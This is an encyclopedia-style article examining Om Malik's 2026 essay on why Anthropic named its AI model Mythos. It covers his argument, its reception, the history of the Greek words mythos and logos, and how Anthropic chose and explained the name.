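# Om Malik's essay on why Anthropic named its AI model Mythos

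## Om Malik, Anthropic and the argument of the essay

*The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) is an essay by the technology writer Om Malik about the name of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Malik published it on his site, om.co, on 7 June 2026. The San Francisco company Anthropic had announced the model two months earlier and had declined to release it to the public. Anthropic presents itself as the developer that takes the dangers of AI seriously. Malik wondered why such a company would give its most powerful model a name that, "in the oldest sense of the word", means a story people receive without verifying it.

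Malik explains the name using two Greek words. *Mythos* means word, speech or story, and he uses it for an account that a community accepts as true without checking it. *Logos* means word, account or reason, and he uses it for a claim that people can question and test. He argues that Anthropic claims to offer logos while asking the public to believe it as people believe a mythos, and that the company admitted this by choosing the name.

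### The author and his last essay

Malik (1966–2026) grew up in New Delhi, earned a chemistry degree and moved to London and then New York to work as a journalist, according to Boing Boing's *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (2026). He was on the team that launched Forbes.com in 1997 and also wrote for the magazines Red Herring and Business 2.0. In 2001 he started Gigaom, a one-man technology blog, at first to promote *Broadbandits*, his book on the financial trickery of the telecom bubble. The blog grew into a media company and research firm. Roush (2026), in *Tech journalist Malik dies at 59*, puts its peak readership at 6.4 million visitors a month. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, provided the seed money, and its *Remembering Our Friend Om Malik* (2026) describes him as the first founder the firm backed. He left professional journalism in 2014 to become a partner there. He kept writing, though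 more slowly and at greater length than in his blogging days.

Malik was gravely ill when he wrote about Mythos. John Gruber, who runs the technology site Daring Fireball and had known Malik for twenty years, recalls in *Om* (2026) that Malik had been in intensive care at Stanford since mid-April. He needed a heart transplant and was writing from his hospital bed, though most of his readers did not know it. Gruber thought Malik's work from those months was some of the best of his career. Malik died on 24 June, aged 59, seventeen days after the essay appeared. It was his last essay, and the only later post on his site was a short notice that he was taking a few days off to read mysteries.

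The essay was published on Sunday, 7 June 2026. Some accounts date it to August, probably because Gruber (2026) linked to it on 3 August. Gruber explained that after the death he had not been able to bring himself to read it. Malik had sent him a private note about the piece, calling it his "last shot". Gruber's post gives the correct publication date but calls it a Monday.

### Anthropic in June 2026

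Anthropic began in 2021 as a breakaway from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *What Is Anthropic?* (2026), an explainer from the Catholic news agency OSV News, reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left a senior post at OpenAI after clashes over how much weight to give safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that must balance its returns against a stated mission. It earns most of its revenue by selling other companies access to its models, which they build into their own products.

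Those models are called Claude, which the developer Willison (2026) defines as Anthropic's family of large language models. Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then produce text, including computer code. Until 2026 Anthropic sold Claude in three tiers, named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest. People in the industry call a model a frontier model when it is among the most capable at the time. Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, which Approved Thoughts (2026) reproduces in part, described Mythos Preview as a "general-purpose, unreleased frontier model" that could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, through a programme named Project Glasswing.

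Anthropic's money matters to Malik's case as much as its model does. Gwern (2026), in *May 2026 News*, lists a funding round in which Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That put it ahead of OpenAI, whose valuation The New Republic reports as $862 billion. Malik's figure of a trillion dollars is less reliable. According to Mentat (2026), it came from thin trading in existing shares, where a handful of eager buyers could move the price. Anthropic had also filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public. The regulator sees the accounts in a confidential filing before the public does, so outsiders still had no audited figures on the day Malik published.

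### What Malik had already written about the company

Early in the essay, Malik calls the naming "authority posing as confessional cosplay", introducing the phrase with "Like I have said". Cosplay is dressing up as a character, so Malik is accusing someone of acting out a confession. He had used the phrase nine days earlier in *Anthropic, AI and The “Numbers” Problem* (2026), a column that explains much of where the essay came from.

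Malik questioned Anthropic's revenue figures because nobody outside the company could verify them. Anthropic said that its annual run rate (one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had climbed from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the spring, and people close to the company put it nearer $40 billion. Investors were valuing the company at 22 to 25 times the $40 billion figure. Malik gave the example of two companies that each report a $40 billion run rate. Existing customers spend 130 percent of what they spent the year before at one company, and 40 percent at the other. The second company is worth a fraction of the first, but an outsider can't tell them apart by their run rates. He also pointed to the money that circulates between AI developers and the cloud companies that invest in them. Anthropic, for example, had promised Amazon's cloud business up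 to $100 billion over time. This reminded him of the deals between telecom firms and their suppliers that he had once spent months untangling.

In two sentences of that column, Malik calls Amodei "more righteous than his peers, but equally disingenuous", and says that telling the US government or the Pope about the havoc Mythos could cause "is just confessional cosplay". He gives no argument for this in the column. His essay of 7 June reads as an attempt to supply one. In it he also extends the charge, which in May covered Anthropic's warnings to powerful people, to the name Mythos.

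Malik has not always been hostile to Anthropic. In the same column he says that he loves Claude and pays $200 a month for it, and for much of the spring he criticized OpenAI more. In a March post, *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (2026), he took OpenAI's offer of guaranteed 17.5 percent returns to private equity firms as a sign that it had "borrowed against the future". A few days later, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, he wrote that Anthropic was "eating their lunch" in sales to businesses. By 3 May, less than a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview, his tone toward Anthropic had soured. In *What to read this weekend* (2026), he described the company as "slowly transforming into the boy who cried wolf".

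### The argument step by step

Malik writes by association, moving from Greece to Rome to the Oval Office and back to Plato. Put in order, his case runs like this:

1. Anthropic justifies its existence by saying that someone has to tell the truth about what AI companies are building. A project like that "runs on logos". It needs evidence, and it needs claims that could turn out to be false.
2. A mythos asks for something else. "You do not verify a mythos. You inhabit it." The community vouches for the story, and that is enough, because the story explains things that people want explained.
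3. In naming the model Mythos, Anthropic is therefore "encoding an instruction". People should not ask for the safety evaluation, the benchmark scores or the table of who owns what. They should receive. As a sign of the same habit Malik quotes an essay of January 2026 in which Amodei calls the coming of powerful AI an inevitable "rite of passage" for the species. Scientists and engineers, Malik says, do not talk that way.
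4. Power has used stories like this before. His examples are the emperor Augustus, the divine right of kings, Manifest Destiny (the belief that the United States was bound to spread across its continent) and Silicon Valley's tales of garages and dropouts. In each, people came to take the story for plain reality.
5. Withholding the model does the same work as the name. Malik calls this "controlled revelation": a speaker chooses which truths to tell, and in what order, so that listeners form a picture that suits the speaker. Every single statement can be defended and the whole still misleads. He adds a flat factual claim, that proof of the model's importance does not exist "in a form that would survive scrutiny".
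6. So do the admissions of danger. Companies normally hide the harm their products might do, and Anthropic talks about it freely. Malik's term is "manufactured credibility". A company makes confessions that cost it little, and then people believe it on matters that would be expensive to check, such as its valuation, its models' abilities and its progress in making them behave as intended. His example is a television interview of November 2025 in which Amodei said that no one had elected him to make such decisions. He went on making them.
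7. A myth also needs witnesses, since "You cannot anoint yourself." On Malik's account Amodei obtained the two best available, the President for worldly legitimacy and the Pope for moral legitimacy.
8. There is a commercial motive. Anthropic has neither the distribution of Google or Microsoft nor the brand recognition of OpenAI, so it promotes a moral ranking of AI companies in which it comes out on top. Malik takes the idea from Nietzsche, who thought that people denied real power invent values that make them superior to those who have it.
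9. The name of the model is thus "the admission, if you know how to read it".

The name matters less to this argument than the essay's title suggests. If Anthropic had called the model Opus 5, the restricted access, the talk of catastrophe and the visits would still have gone ahead, and Malik could have made nearly every complaint he makes about them. The word Mythos gives him the first three steps of the argument and the last one, which together claim that the company knew what it was doing and left a trace of it in public. The name proves very little if the conduct turns out to be innocent, and is hardly needed if the conduct is as he describes.

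Malik's claim that the name is an instruction is also hard to reconcile with his claim that it is an admission. "Successful mythos never feels like a story", he writes, and he says the Americans who used the phrase Manifest Destiny did not experience it as one. But Anthropic named its product with the Greek word for story. This warns readers who know the word, and the rest can hardly follow an instruction written in it. The most likely way to reconcile the claims is to suppose that a large audience picks up only a sense of grandeur while a small one reads the confession. Malik hints at this when he adds "if you know how to read it", but he never says which audience the company had in mind.

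Malik is more accepting of myth at the start of the essay than at the end. He introduces mythos and logos as complements, where mythos explains why a thing matters and logos explains how it works, and says he has combined them for most of his career. On that view, a company may tell a grand story about its product if it also supplies evidence. So the accusation has to be that Anthropic offered the story in place of evidence, which depends on what it published and who could check it.

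### The three features

Toward the end of the essay, Malik says that every significant use of myth has three features in common. It operates where evidence is "unavailable or inconvenient". The names it uses already contain the conclusion; his examples are Manifest, Divine, Destiny and Mythos. And it requires "an inside and an outside", separating trusted people from untrusted ones. He concludes that this is "a priesthood", not "a security policy".

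This is the most quotable passage in the essay, and Boing Boing's obituary reprints it whole. It is a looser test than it sounds, because "unavailable or inconvenient" covers two very different situations. Nobody can be reproached for lacking evidence about what AI will do in ten years, since it is unavailable to everyone, including honest people. The reproach applies only when evidence is inconvenient, which means someone would like it to stay out of sight.

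Malik's point about names fits his older examples better than his new one. "Manifest" means obvious, so anyone who says "Manifest Destiny" asserts that the matter needs no debate. "Divine right" likewise contains the claim that God granted the right. But "Mythos" contains no claim about the model, including whether it can break into computers.

A priesthood divides insiders from outsiders, and so does a hospital pharmacy or anyone else who restricts a dangerous thing for good reasons. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what the insiders can check, whether they may report what they find, and whether outsiders will get access later. Malik asks none of these questions about Project Glasswing. He says that it is opaque and that its name, taken from a butterfly with transparent wings, is a show of openness.

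### How readers received it

The developer Manton Reece linked to the essay on 8 June, calling it "a great blog post" and quoting the lines about the butterfly. In the essay's comments, one reader who had followed Malik since about 2004 said it was his best, and another called it the best piece of writing about AI in 2026. After 24 June, readers left condolences instead, including some who had discovered Malik only through the news of his death. In August, Gruber called the essay "Truly insightful" and singled out the comparison between Augustus and Amodei.

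Most of this response is admiration for the writing, and much of it is grief. Hardly anyone tested the argument. But The New Republic shared Malik's suspicion, complaining at about the same time that Amodei was once again promising vast benefits and threatening catastrophe from the same products. This is close to Malik's picture of him as a prophet of both salvation and doom.

Two of the comments engage with the case. One reader brought up Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in fully automated weapons, and asked whether that public display of principle was also part of the myth-making. It is a good question, but the essay doesn't mention the episode. The other comment, a single line, is the only open dissent. That reader thought Anthropic "just called it mythos" because it was the next size up after haiku, sonnet and opus.

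### Effect and intent

The dissenting reader may well be right, but that would refute only half of Malik's case. A company can choose a name for a dull reason and still make people credulous, or try to make them credulous and fail. Malik conflates intention and effect throughout. He is describing effects on an audience when he says that a confession of danger works as "inoculation against scrutiny", or that a photograph with the President makes regulation feel like interference. He is describing intentions when he says that Amodei "is making the same calculation" as Augustus, or that collecting both a President and a Pope "is no accident". He closes by claiming both, saying that Anthropic needs people "in the wrong mode".

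Malik cites no study or comparison showing that the name Mythos made people ask for less proof of Anthropic's claims. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same launch announcement, one with the name Mythos and one with a plain version number, and asking each how much proof it wanted before believing the claims. Failing that, one could check whether journalists, customers and officials asked for less evidence after April 2026 than before. The little evidence in Malik's own writing suggests the opposite effect. The name made him and his commenters suspicious, though readers of a sceptical technology blog are hardly a fair sample of the public. Investors support his case better, since he thought they were accepting Anthropic's numbers on faith. But in May he attributed this to their fear of missing out and didn't mention the model's name. According to Mentat, sales had also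 already reached a rate of roughly $30 billion by March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A claim about Anthropic's intent needs evidence from inside the company, such as who proposed the name, which alternatives the company rejected, and what it said about the choice at the time. Malik calls Amodei "the man who named the model" without giving a source, and he does not mention the explanation of the name that Anthropic published on launch day. He credits the terms "controlled revelation" and "manufactured credibility" to "behavioral experts" but identifies none of them. Otherwise, he argues that because the name, the secrecy and the confessions all helped Anthropic, the company must have planned them for that purpose.

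That inference is weak, because a sincere company would have done many of the same things. If its managers believed that a model was dangerous, they would warn people about it, limit who could use it, and talk to governments and perhaps to churches. Better evidence would come from occasions when sincerity and salesmanship called for different actions, especially if the company's stance harmed its interests. The Pentagon dispute that the commenter raised looks like one. OSV News reports that in February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a risk to national security, and that Anthropic attributed the ban to its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Malik might have answered that the dispute also helped the company's reputation, but he could not easily have argued that the company lost little by it.

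In a July 2025 interview that OSV News quotes, Amodei said he warned about the risks of AI "so that we don't have to slow down". So the warnings had a strategic purpose, as Malik suspected. But Amodei stated that purpose openly to a journalist almost a year before the essay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a design that only a careful reader of Greek could detect.

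## What the Greek word mythos meant

In the poetry of Homer and Hesiod, the oldest surviving Greek literature (around the eighth and seventh centuries BC), *mythos* usually means a speech, often by someone who expects obedience. Malik claims that the word's oldest sense was a story people receive rather than verify, but a sense close to this developed only later. The sharp contrast he draws between *mythos* and *logos* owes a great deal to modern Europe.

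### Homer and Hesiod

Dictionaries long treated *mythos* in Homer as a general word for speech, interchangeable with *epos*. The classicist Richard Martin (1989) doubted this in *Performance, Speech-Act, and Utterance*, the first chapter of his book *The Language of Heroes*, because Homer seldom uses two words with the same meaning. Martin examined all 167 places in the *Iliad* where the noun or its related verb occurs, and in 155 of them he found a command, proposal, threat, or boast. He concluded that a *mythos* in Homer is an authoritative speech, usually long and public, by someone who has power or claims it. An *epos* is an utterance of any kind, ideally a short one.

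Early in the poem, a priest named Chryses comes to the Greek camp, and King Agamemnon sends him away with a harsh mythos. The old man is afraid and obeys it. In the second book, Odysseus goes round the camp to restore order, holding back the kings and other prominent men with mild *epea* (the plural of epos). He drives the common soldiers along with a sceptre and berates them with a mythos, telling them to sit still and listen to men stronger than they are.

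Neither speech is a story, and neither speaker asks to be believed. A command can't be true or false, so the soldiers have nothing to verify. Malik could reply that they still obey without asking for reasons, which is what he fears from Anthropic's audience. But Homer's heroes argue with a mythos when they have the standing to. When the Trojan elder Antenor proposes giving Helen back, Paris tells him to think of a better mythos. Old Nestor praises a mythos by the young Diomedes, but says it is incomplete and gives a fuller one himself.

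Martin's distinction has exceptions, since Homer sometimes uses both words for the same speech. Martin explains this by treating mythos as a specific kind of epos, as an order is a kind of remark. Malik's claim also fails under the older dictionaries' definition, because they treat mythos as a general word for speech, not a word for an unverified story.

The historian of religions Bruce Lincoln found the same link between mythos and power, and also that early logos did not mean reasoned argument. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Theorizing Myth* (2000), a review of Lincoln's 1999 book of that name, he showed that mythos in Hesiod is true, manly speech, while logos is falsehood that the poet associates with women. Homer uses the word logos only twice, for the talk with which Patroclus cheers a wounded comrade and for the soft, wily words with which the nymph Calypso tries to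 make Odysseus forget his home. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, the god Hermes puts lies and wily *logoi* into Pandora, the first woman. When Hesiod promises in the same poem to tell his brother the truth, he uses the verb related to mythos.

So a Greek of this period who wanted to warn people about smooth talk might well have called it logos. But the pattern isn't perfectly consistent. Hesiod also uses logos for his tale of the five ages of mankind, the sort of story people now call a myth. The French classicist Marcel Detienne, whose work Martin cites, traced the use of mythos to mean "tale" or "lie" as far back as Hesiodic poetry.

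### The fifth century

Around 500 BC, Hecataeus of Miletus opened a book on the genealogies of Greek families by introducing his own account with the verb related to mythos. He said he would write what he thought true, because the logoi of the Greeks were "many and ridiculous". This is the reverse of Malik's contrast, since here the mythos is the reliable account and the logoi are the nonsense.

*Thoughts on Myth and Religion in Early Greek Historiography* (2009), by the classicist Robert Fowler, gives the best explanation of how mythos lost its respectability. Hecataeus demanded respect as an authority, but so did all his rivals, and they contradicted him and one another. Once writers routinely challenged such claims, they could use mythos to mock a rival's pretentious pronouncement. The historian Herodotus, writing later in the century, uses the noun only twice, both times with scorn. He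 applies it to a foolish tale about Heracles in Egypt and to a theory about Ocean, the river that supposedly ran round the edge of the world. He complains that the man who proposed the theory has moved his mythos into the realm of the invisible, where nobody can refute it.

Malik would have done well to quote that passage, which supports his argument much better than anything in Homer. Herodotus objects to a claim because nobody can test it, and Malik makes the same objection when he calls Amodei's predictions of catastrophe and salvation "unfalsifiable". But Herodotus uses the word to insult somebody else's theory, whereas Anthropic applied it to its own product.

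Other writers of the time used the word both ways. The poet Pindar speaks of *mythoi* embroidered with lies, and elsewhere calls his own poetry a mythos. Fowler sums up this attitude as "my mythos is true, but your mythos is false", and defines a mythos in this period as "a contestable story about the past and/or about gods". This definition fits poorly with Malik's account, in which a mythos needs no support beyond the community's word. Greeks began to use the word in its new sense when they were arguing about such stories and no longer simply accepted them.

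The formal contrast between mythos and logos probably came from the sophists, travelling teachers who charged for lessons in persuasive speaking. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, the most famous sophist, Protagoras, asks his listeners whether he should make his point with a mythos or argue it through in a logos. He decides the mythos will be more pleasant, tells a story about Prometheus, and later turns to argument. Fowler thinks the distinction goes back to the real Protagoras, who meant the story to be as convincing as the argument. He made the full case in a 2011 article, *Mythos and Logos*. In the preface to his collected essays, *Myth, Mythography and Historiography* (2026), he describes the article as an attempt to find middle ground in an old debate, and he still stresses Protagoras's contribution.

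Lincoln, by contrast, argues that mythos kept its authority into the fourth century. The publisher's summary of his *Theorizing Myth* attributes the word's eventual loss of authority to struggles over who had the right to speak, as writing spread and Athens became a democracy. The Bryn Mawr reviewer found the late date unconvincing because Lincoln leaves out Herodotus and Thucydides, whose usage counts against it. Both accounts agree that the early word had to do with authority.

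The closest ancient match to Malik's definition comes from the critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus, who worked in Rome in the first century BC, some six or seven centuries after Homer. He says, in Fowler's translation, that the early historians included some myths "believed from time immemorial". People received these stories, and nobody seems to have verified them.

### Plato and Aristotle

Malik cites Plato to criticize Anthropic. He says Plato spent his career distinguishing the philosopher, who seeks truth, from the sophist, who manufactures persuasion. Malik adds that Plato thought mythos was useful for teaching the young but dangerous when adults accept it in place of argument.

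Plato's dialogues offer good evidence for this reading. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates gets a celebrated orator to agree that rhetoric produces belief without knowledge. In the *Republic*, he says that the first stories people tell children are false on the whole but contain some truth, and he wants the founders of his ideal city to supervise the storytellers. The main speaker of the *Sophist* complains that earlier philosophers each told a mythos about what exists, as if their readers were children. Malik doesn't mention this last passage, but it matches the view he attributes to Plato almost exactly.

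But Plato also wrote myths for adults, including the one that ends the *Gorgias*. After failing to win over Callicles, an ambitious politician who thinks the strong should take what they like, Socrates describes how judges in the afterlife examine the naked souls of the dead. In the translation given by *The Invention of Mythic Truth in Antiquity* (2009), he introduces this as a story "which you will consider a myth", but which he considers a logos and will tell as the truth. The choice of word here depends on whether the speaker believes the story.

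In the *Timaeus*, a dialogue about the origin of the universe, the main speaker, Timaeus, describes how a divine craftsman built the cosmos. He calls his account sometimes a likely mythos and sometimes a likely logos. Lloyd (2021), in *The Challenge of 'Mythology'*, explains that Plato wanted the best available account of a subject on which he thought proof impossible. Timaeus says that human beings should accept the likely mythos and look for nothing beyond it. This is close to "receive rather than verify", but Timaeus is being modest about what anyone can know. Plato evidently thought it acceptable to tell a mythos where proof was impossible, provided the speaker admitted that it was only likely.

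The noble lie in the *Republic* fits Malik's definition even better. Socrates proposes telling the citizens that they grew inside the earth, and that the god who formed them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. He would like the rulers to believe it too. He calls the tale a mythos, and he and his companion agree that the first generation will not accept it, though later ones may. Here an authority spreads a story, people come to accept it as fact, and it keeps them in their social class. But Socrates recommends doing this, so Plato is a poor source to cite against the practice.

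Plato uses *mythos* and *logos* too loosely to support a rule about which word is pejorative. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *From Myth to Reason?* (2000), a review of essays edited by the classicist Richard Buxton, reports Penelope Murray's finding that Plato applies the two terms inconsistently. It also reports Christopher Rowe's argument that Socrates's whole description of the ideal city counts as a myth, partly because it is provisional and better knowledge might require changes to it.

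Malik's point about sophistry doesn't depend on the word mythos. Alloggio (2019), in *Hic Sunt Leones*, observes that Plato had to keep distinguishing the philosopher from the sophist because their logos was so similar. A sophist is typically someone who abuses argument. When Malik describes the sophist as "selecting, sequencing, and presenting" to produce belief, he is describing a dishonest logos. If Anthropic published only its flattering test results, that would be sophistry in Plato's sense whatever the model was called, and critics would expose it by finding the missing results.

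Aristotle, Plato's pupil, gave the word a technical meaning. In his *Poetics*, the mythos of a tragedy is its plot, the arrangement of the incidents, which he calls the soul of the play. Each event should follow from earlier ones by necessity or probability, so a critic can fault a mythos for how its events connect, but not for departing from the facts. Thomas Johansen, another contributor to Buxton's volume, found that Aristotle elsewhere used mythos as a term of abuse for Herodotus's more fanciful stories and as a name for false explanations. But Aristotle also thought that some myths preserved scraps of knowledge from an advanced civilisation that a catastrophe had destroyed.

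### The modern contrast

The neat opposition in Malik's essay has a more recent history. According to Glenn Most, whose paper the Bryn Mawr review summarises, readers before the eighteenth century regarded myths either as false or as allegories in which a wise man had hidden his meaning. The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico and the German classicist Christian Gottlob Heyne then began to treat them as the way a whole early people understood the world. In the nineteenth century Nietzsche, whom Malik also quotes, said that a culture needs myth to hold it together.

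The German scholar Wilhelm Nestle gave the contrast its best-known form in *Vom Mythos zum Logos* ("From Myth to Reason"), published in 1940. On its opening page, quoted in the Theopolis Institute's *From Myth to Reason* (2022), Nestle calls mythos and logos "the two poles between which man's mental life oscillates". He held that mythic imagination was involuntary and worked in images, that logical thought was deliberate and worked in concepts, and that the Greeks had moved from the first to the second. Lloyd calls the idea of this progression a "grotesque oversimplification", pointing out that Greeks could use the two words interchangeably, and Most considers Nestle's account out of date even for 1940.

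Most scholars now side with the critics, but some of the contrast survives. Fowler argues that Plato undeniably distinguished imagination from reason, and that refusing to use the two terms would misrepresent part of intellectual history. In his view, scholars went wrong after the Enlightenment, when they attributed the qualities of particular tales to the minds of the people who told them. They came to believe that rational mentalities had replaced "mythical mentalities". Malik does something similar when he writes that the name cues people to operate in "mythos-mode" and not "logos-mode". He may be right that people have two such modes and that a product name can switch them from one to the other, but this is a claim about psychology that the history of a Greek word can't support.

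Malik differs from Nestle in calling mythos and logos complements. The best-known popular version of that idea comes from Karen Armstrong, a British writer on religion. In *The Battle for God* (2000), she argued that premodern people needed logos for practical affairs and mythos for questions of meaning, and that they grasped a mythos by living it in ritual, without expecting proof. Malik names no source, but his version closely resembles hers. Armstrong also warned against basing practical policy on a mythos. Malik could have used that warning to make a simpler accusation than the one he made, since deciding who may use a dangerous computer program is a practical matter. But Armstrong's distinction doesn't fit Greek usage, because the mythos in the *Timaeus* is largely about how things work, including the geometry of the elements.

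Malik's definition is much closer to what modern scholars mean by "myth", though he presents it as ancient. Fowler (2017), in *What's in a Myth?*, quotes Walter Burkert's definition, the most familiar one: a traditional tale with "partial reference to something of collective importance". Fowler himself would count any story that explains something of collective importance, including the stories historians tell. He also says that Greeks heard about the gods from their parents, saw them on coins and passed their shrines every day, so explanations that look circular to an outsider seemed to them to state what everyone knew. This is very close to Malik's idea of a story that people inhabit.

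### Which meaning helps Malik most

Malik's claim is right only in that mythos came to mean traditional stories that people believed without proof, and that modern scholars made this its main meaning. He could have said just that and lost very little. His mistake was the phrase "in the oldest sense of the word", which makes it sound as if only an expert could uncover the name's meaning.

The actual oldest sense of *mythos* would have supported part of Malik's argument better. He says the name encodes an instruction, and a Homeric *mythos* very often is an instruction. He also complains that Anthropic divides people into the trusted and the untrusted, and Odysseus makes a similar division when he reasons with the kings and shouts at the soldiers. Lincoln's general theory of myth, which the Bryn Mawr review quotes as "ideology in narrative form", would also have helped his case. It holds that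 people tell myths to make a ranking look natural, which fits Malik's complaint about Anthropic's moral ranking of AI companies.

The older sense would not have supported the other half of Malik's case, though. A Homeric speaker asserts his authority in public and in full detail, while Malik accuses Anthropic of concealment. The older sense also has no built-in contrast with evidence, so Malik can't use it to say that Anthropic named its model after "the category of claim that is exempt from evidence". For that he needs Herodotus's passage on Ocean, which means that no single period of Greek supports his whole argument.

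A Greek name might still make people less critical, regardless of its meaning. Fowler gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor that his heart always beats fast. The doctor examines him and says he has tachycardia, which is Greek for a fast heartbeat. The patient goes home relieved because a learned label feels like an explanation, especially to someone who knows no Greek. "Mythos" could impress people in the same way, but so could another Greek name, such as "Logos".

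## How Anthropic chose and explained the name

Anthropic arrived at the name Mythos gradually, two years after it began naming models after things people write, and it explained the word differently in March and April 2026. Malik, however, treats the naming as one deliberate act with one meaning.

### From Haiku to Mythos

Anthropic's early models had plain names such as Claude 2 and Claude Instant. On 4 March 2024 the company announced its third generation, a family of three models named, "in ascending order of capability", Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reprints the announcement. Customers could choose a model by weighing intelligence against speed and cost. The two smaller models' names are a mild joke about length, since a haiku has seventeen syllables and a sonnet has fourteen lines. Opus is Latin for "work" and implies no particular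 size, though many people will think of a magnum opus. This left no obvious name for a model bigger than Opus.

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026, according to the system card, the technical report it published with the model. The public found out a month later by accident. Anthropic had misconfigured the software that manages its website and left unpublished documents where outsiders could find them, including a draft post announcing the model. Fortune broke the story on 26 March, as its reporter Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

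The researcher Peter Wildeford read the draft as describing a fourth tier of Claude, larger and more expensive than Opus. His summary appears in *AI #162*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The leaked drafts used two names, Mythos and Capybara, the second after a large South American rodent.

The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/034* (2026) lists an August application for the words CLAUDE MYTHOS, covering chatbot software. The application claims priority from a filing in Jamaica on 27 March, the day after the leak. If the applicant was Anthropic, as seems likely, the company had settled on Mythos by then, eleven days before the launch.

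A small publishing product called MythOS had already been online since late 2017, and its maker had recently rebuilt it with Anthropic's tools. *Glasswing and Mythos*, a blog post by the naming consultancy River and Wolf, points out that putting "Claude" in front of "Mythos" makes the trade mark stronger.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By late May it was referring to "Mythos-class" models, and on 9 June it released one such model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users, who got it with fewer safeguards. Version 5.1 of each followed in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes the pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Version 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic also kept using the older names, and in October it was offering Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 alongside Mythos 5.1.

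### What Anthropic said the words meant

According to the leaked draft, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic chose the name "to evoke the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas". This describes a language model reasonably well, since such a model learns from a vast range of texts and can connect what it finds in them, but it stretches the meaning of the Greek word. The nearest ancient sense is probably Aristotle's "plot", since a plot connects events.

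By 7 April the explanation had changed. A footnote in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page for Mythos Preview, derived the name from the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" and defined it as "the system of stories through which civilizations made sense of the world". "Utterance" is a fair translation, and closer to Homer's usage than anything in Malik's essay. The "system of stories" is a modern English sense, since for a Greek a mythos was ordinarily one speech or one story. Anthropic moves from the ancient word to the modern concept without marking the change, as Malik does when he appeals to the word's "oldest sense".

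Malik and Anthropic both use "mythos" to mean the stories by which a society understands itself. Malik writes that a mythos "provides a framework that holds the world together". He adds that nobody checks those stories, which Anthropic doesn't mention.

The footnote would have partly helped Malik, because it shows that Anthropic knew the word meant a story and had whole civilisations in mind, which is a grand association for a software product. But it also weakens his claim that the name is "the admission, if you know how to read it". Anthropic explained the name in plain English on the page that introduced the model, so readers didn't need to know Greek to understand it. Hardly anyone may have noticed, though, since few people read the footnotes to a product announcement.

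Anthropic did not say why a system of stories was a good name for a program that was attracting attention for breaking into computers. River and Wolf, whose business is naming, thought both Glasswing and Mythos were exemplary names. They interpreted Glasswing as making hidden flaws visible, and Mythos as understanding what those flaws mean, because a story organises facts. This interpretation is generous, and nothing in Anthropic's footnote supports it.

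Anthropic also explained the second name, Fable, in a footnote. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* traces it to the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", and calls this "akin to the Greek mythos". WEHD's *Fable sb*, an entry in a historical dictionary, confirms the Latin derivation. It traces *fabula* to a verb meaning "to speak" and lists senses including discourse, story and the plot of a play. The last sense matches Aristotle's use of *mythos*. However, the two words are akin only in meaning, because they come from different roots.

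English speakers have long used "fable" differently. The first meaning in the same dictionary entry is a fictitious narrative, "a story not founded on fact", with examples going back to about 1300. Most people today probably think of Aesop and talking animals. Anthropic instead chose a Latin sense that suited it better.

Mythic Journeys' *Mythic Glossary* quotes a handbook on myth by the scholar William Doty, who says the Romans preferred the Latin word *fabula* because the Greek *mythos* had become associated with trivial stories. If Doty is right, an educated Roman might have thought Fable the more dignified of Anthropic's two names.

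Malik wrote that a mythos was "Not a lie. Not a fable. Not history." Two days later, Anthropic used Fable as the public name for a Mythos-class model and told its customers that the two words meant much the same thing. Malik never wrote about this, and the timing was surely a coincidence, because a company doesn't name and launch a product in two days.

### Three explanations for the name

The dissenting commenter under Malik's essay thought Mythos was simply the next size up. The model is indeed larger than Opus, costs more and sits above it in the range. The leaked draft presented a new tier, and in June Anthropic defined Mythos-class models as a tier "above our Opus class in capability". After the initial research period, Mythos Preview cost $25 for a million input tokens and $125 for a million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That was five times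 the price of Opus 4.8, which cost $5 and $25 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

The commenter's theory does less well with Fable. If names indicate size, one model shouldn't have two of them, and a fable is usually much shorter than anything people would call an opus. By June, Anthropic was using the newer names to show which safeguards a customer got. The theory also fails to explain why the company picked this particular big word. Mowshowitz suggested Symphony, Epos or Epic soon after the leak, and any of them would have sounded larger than Opus. (Between *epos* and *mythos*, though, Anthropic did choose the bigger word by Homer's usage.)

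Anthropic's stated meaning better explains the name Fable. If the company picked Mythos because it meant a story that people tell, the Latin counterpart was a natural name for a second version of the same model. However, the company changed its explanation, which weakens this account. If it had chosen the word for its Greek meaning, the March draft would probably have mentioned stories, but the quoted reason is about knowledge and ideas. Perhaps two employees each wrote down what they thought the name conveyed, or perhaps people at Anthropic liked the sound first and looked for a meaning afterwards, as happens with many product names.

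If Malik is right, the name was meant to stop people asking for things like the safety evaluation and the benchmark results. Anthropic published both on the day it announced the model. It says in the system card that this was the first one it had published for a model it did not put on general sale. Outsiders may not have been able to confirm the card's contents, but a company that wanted nobody to ask about safety tests had little reason to publish a long document about them.

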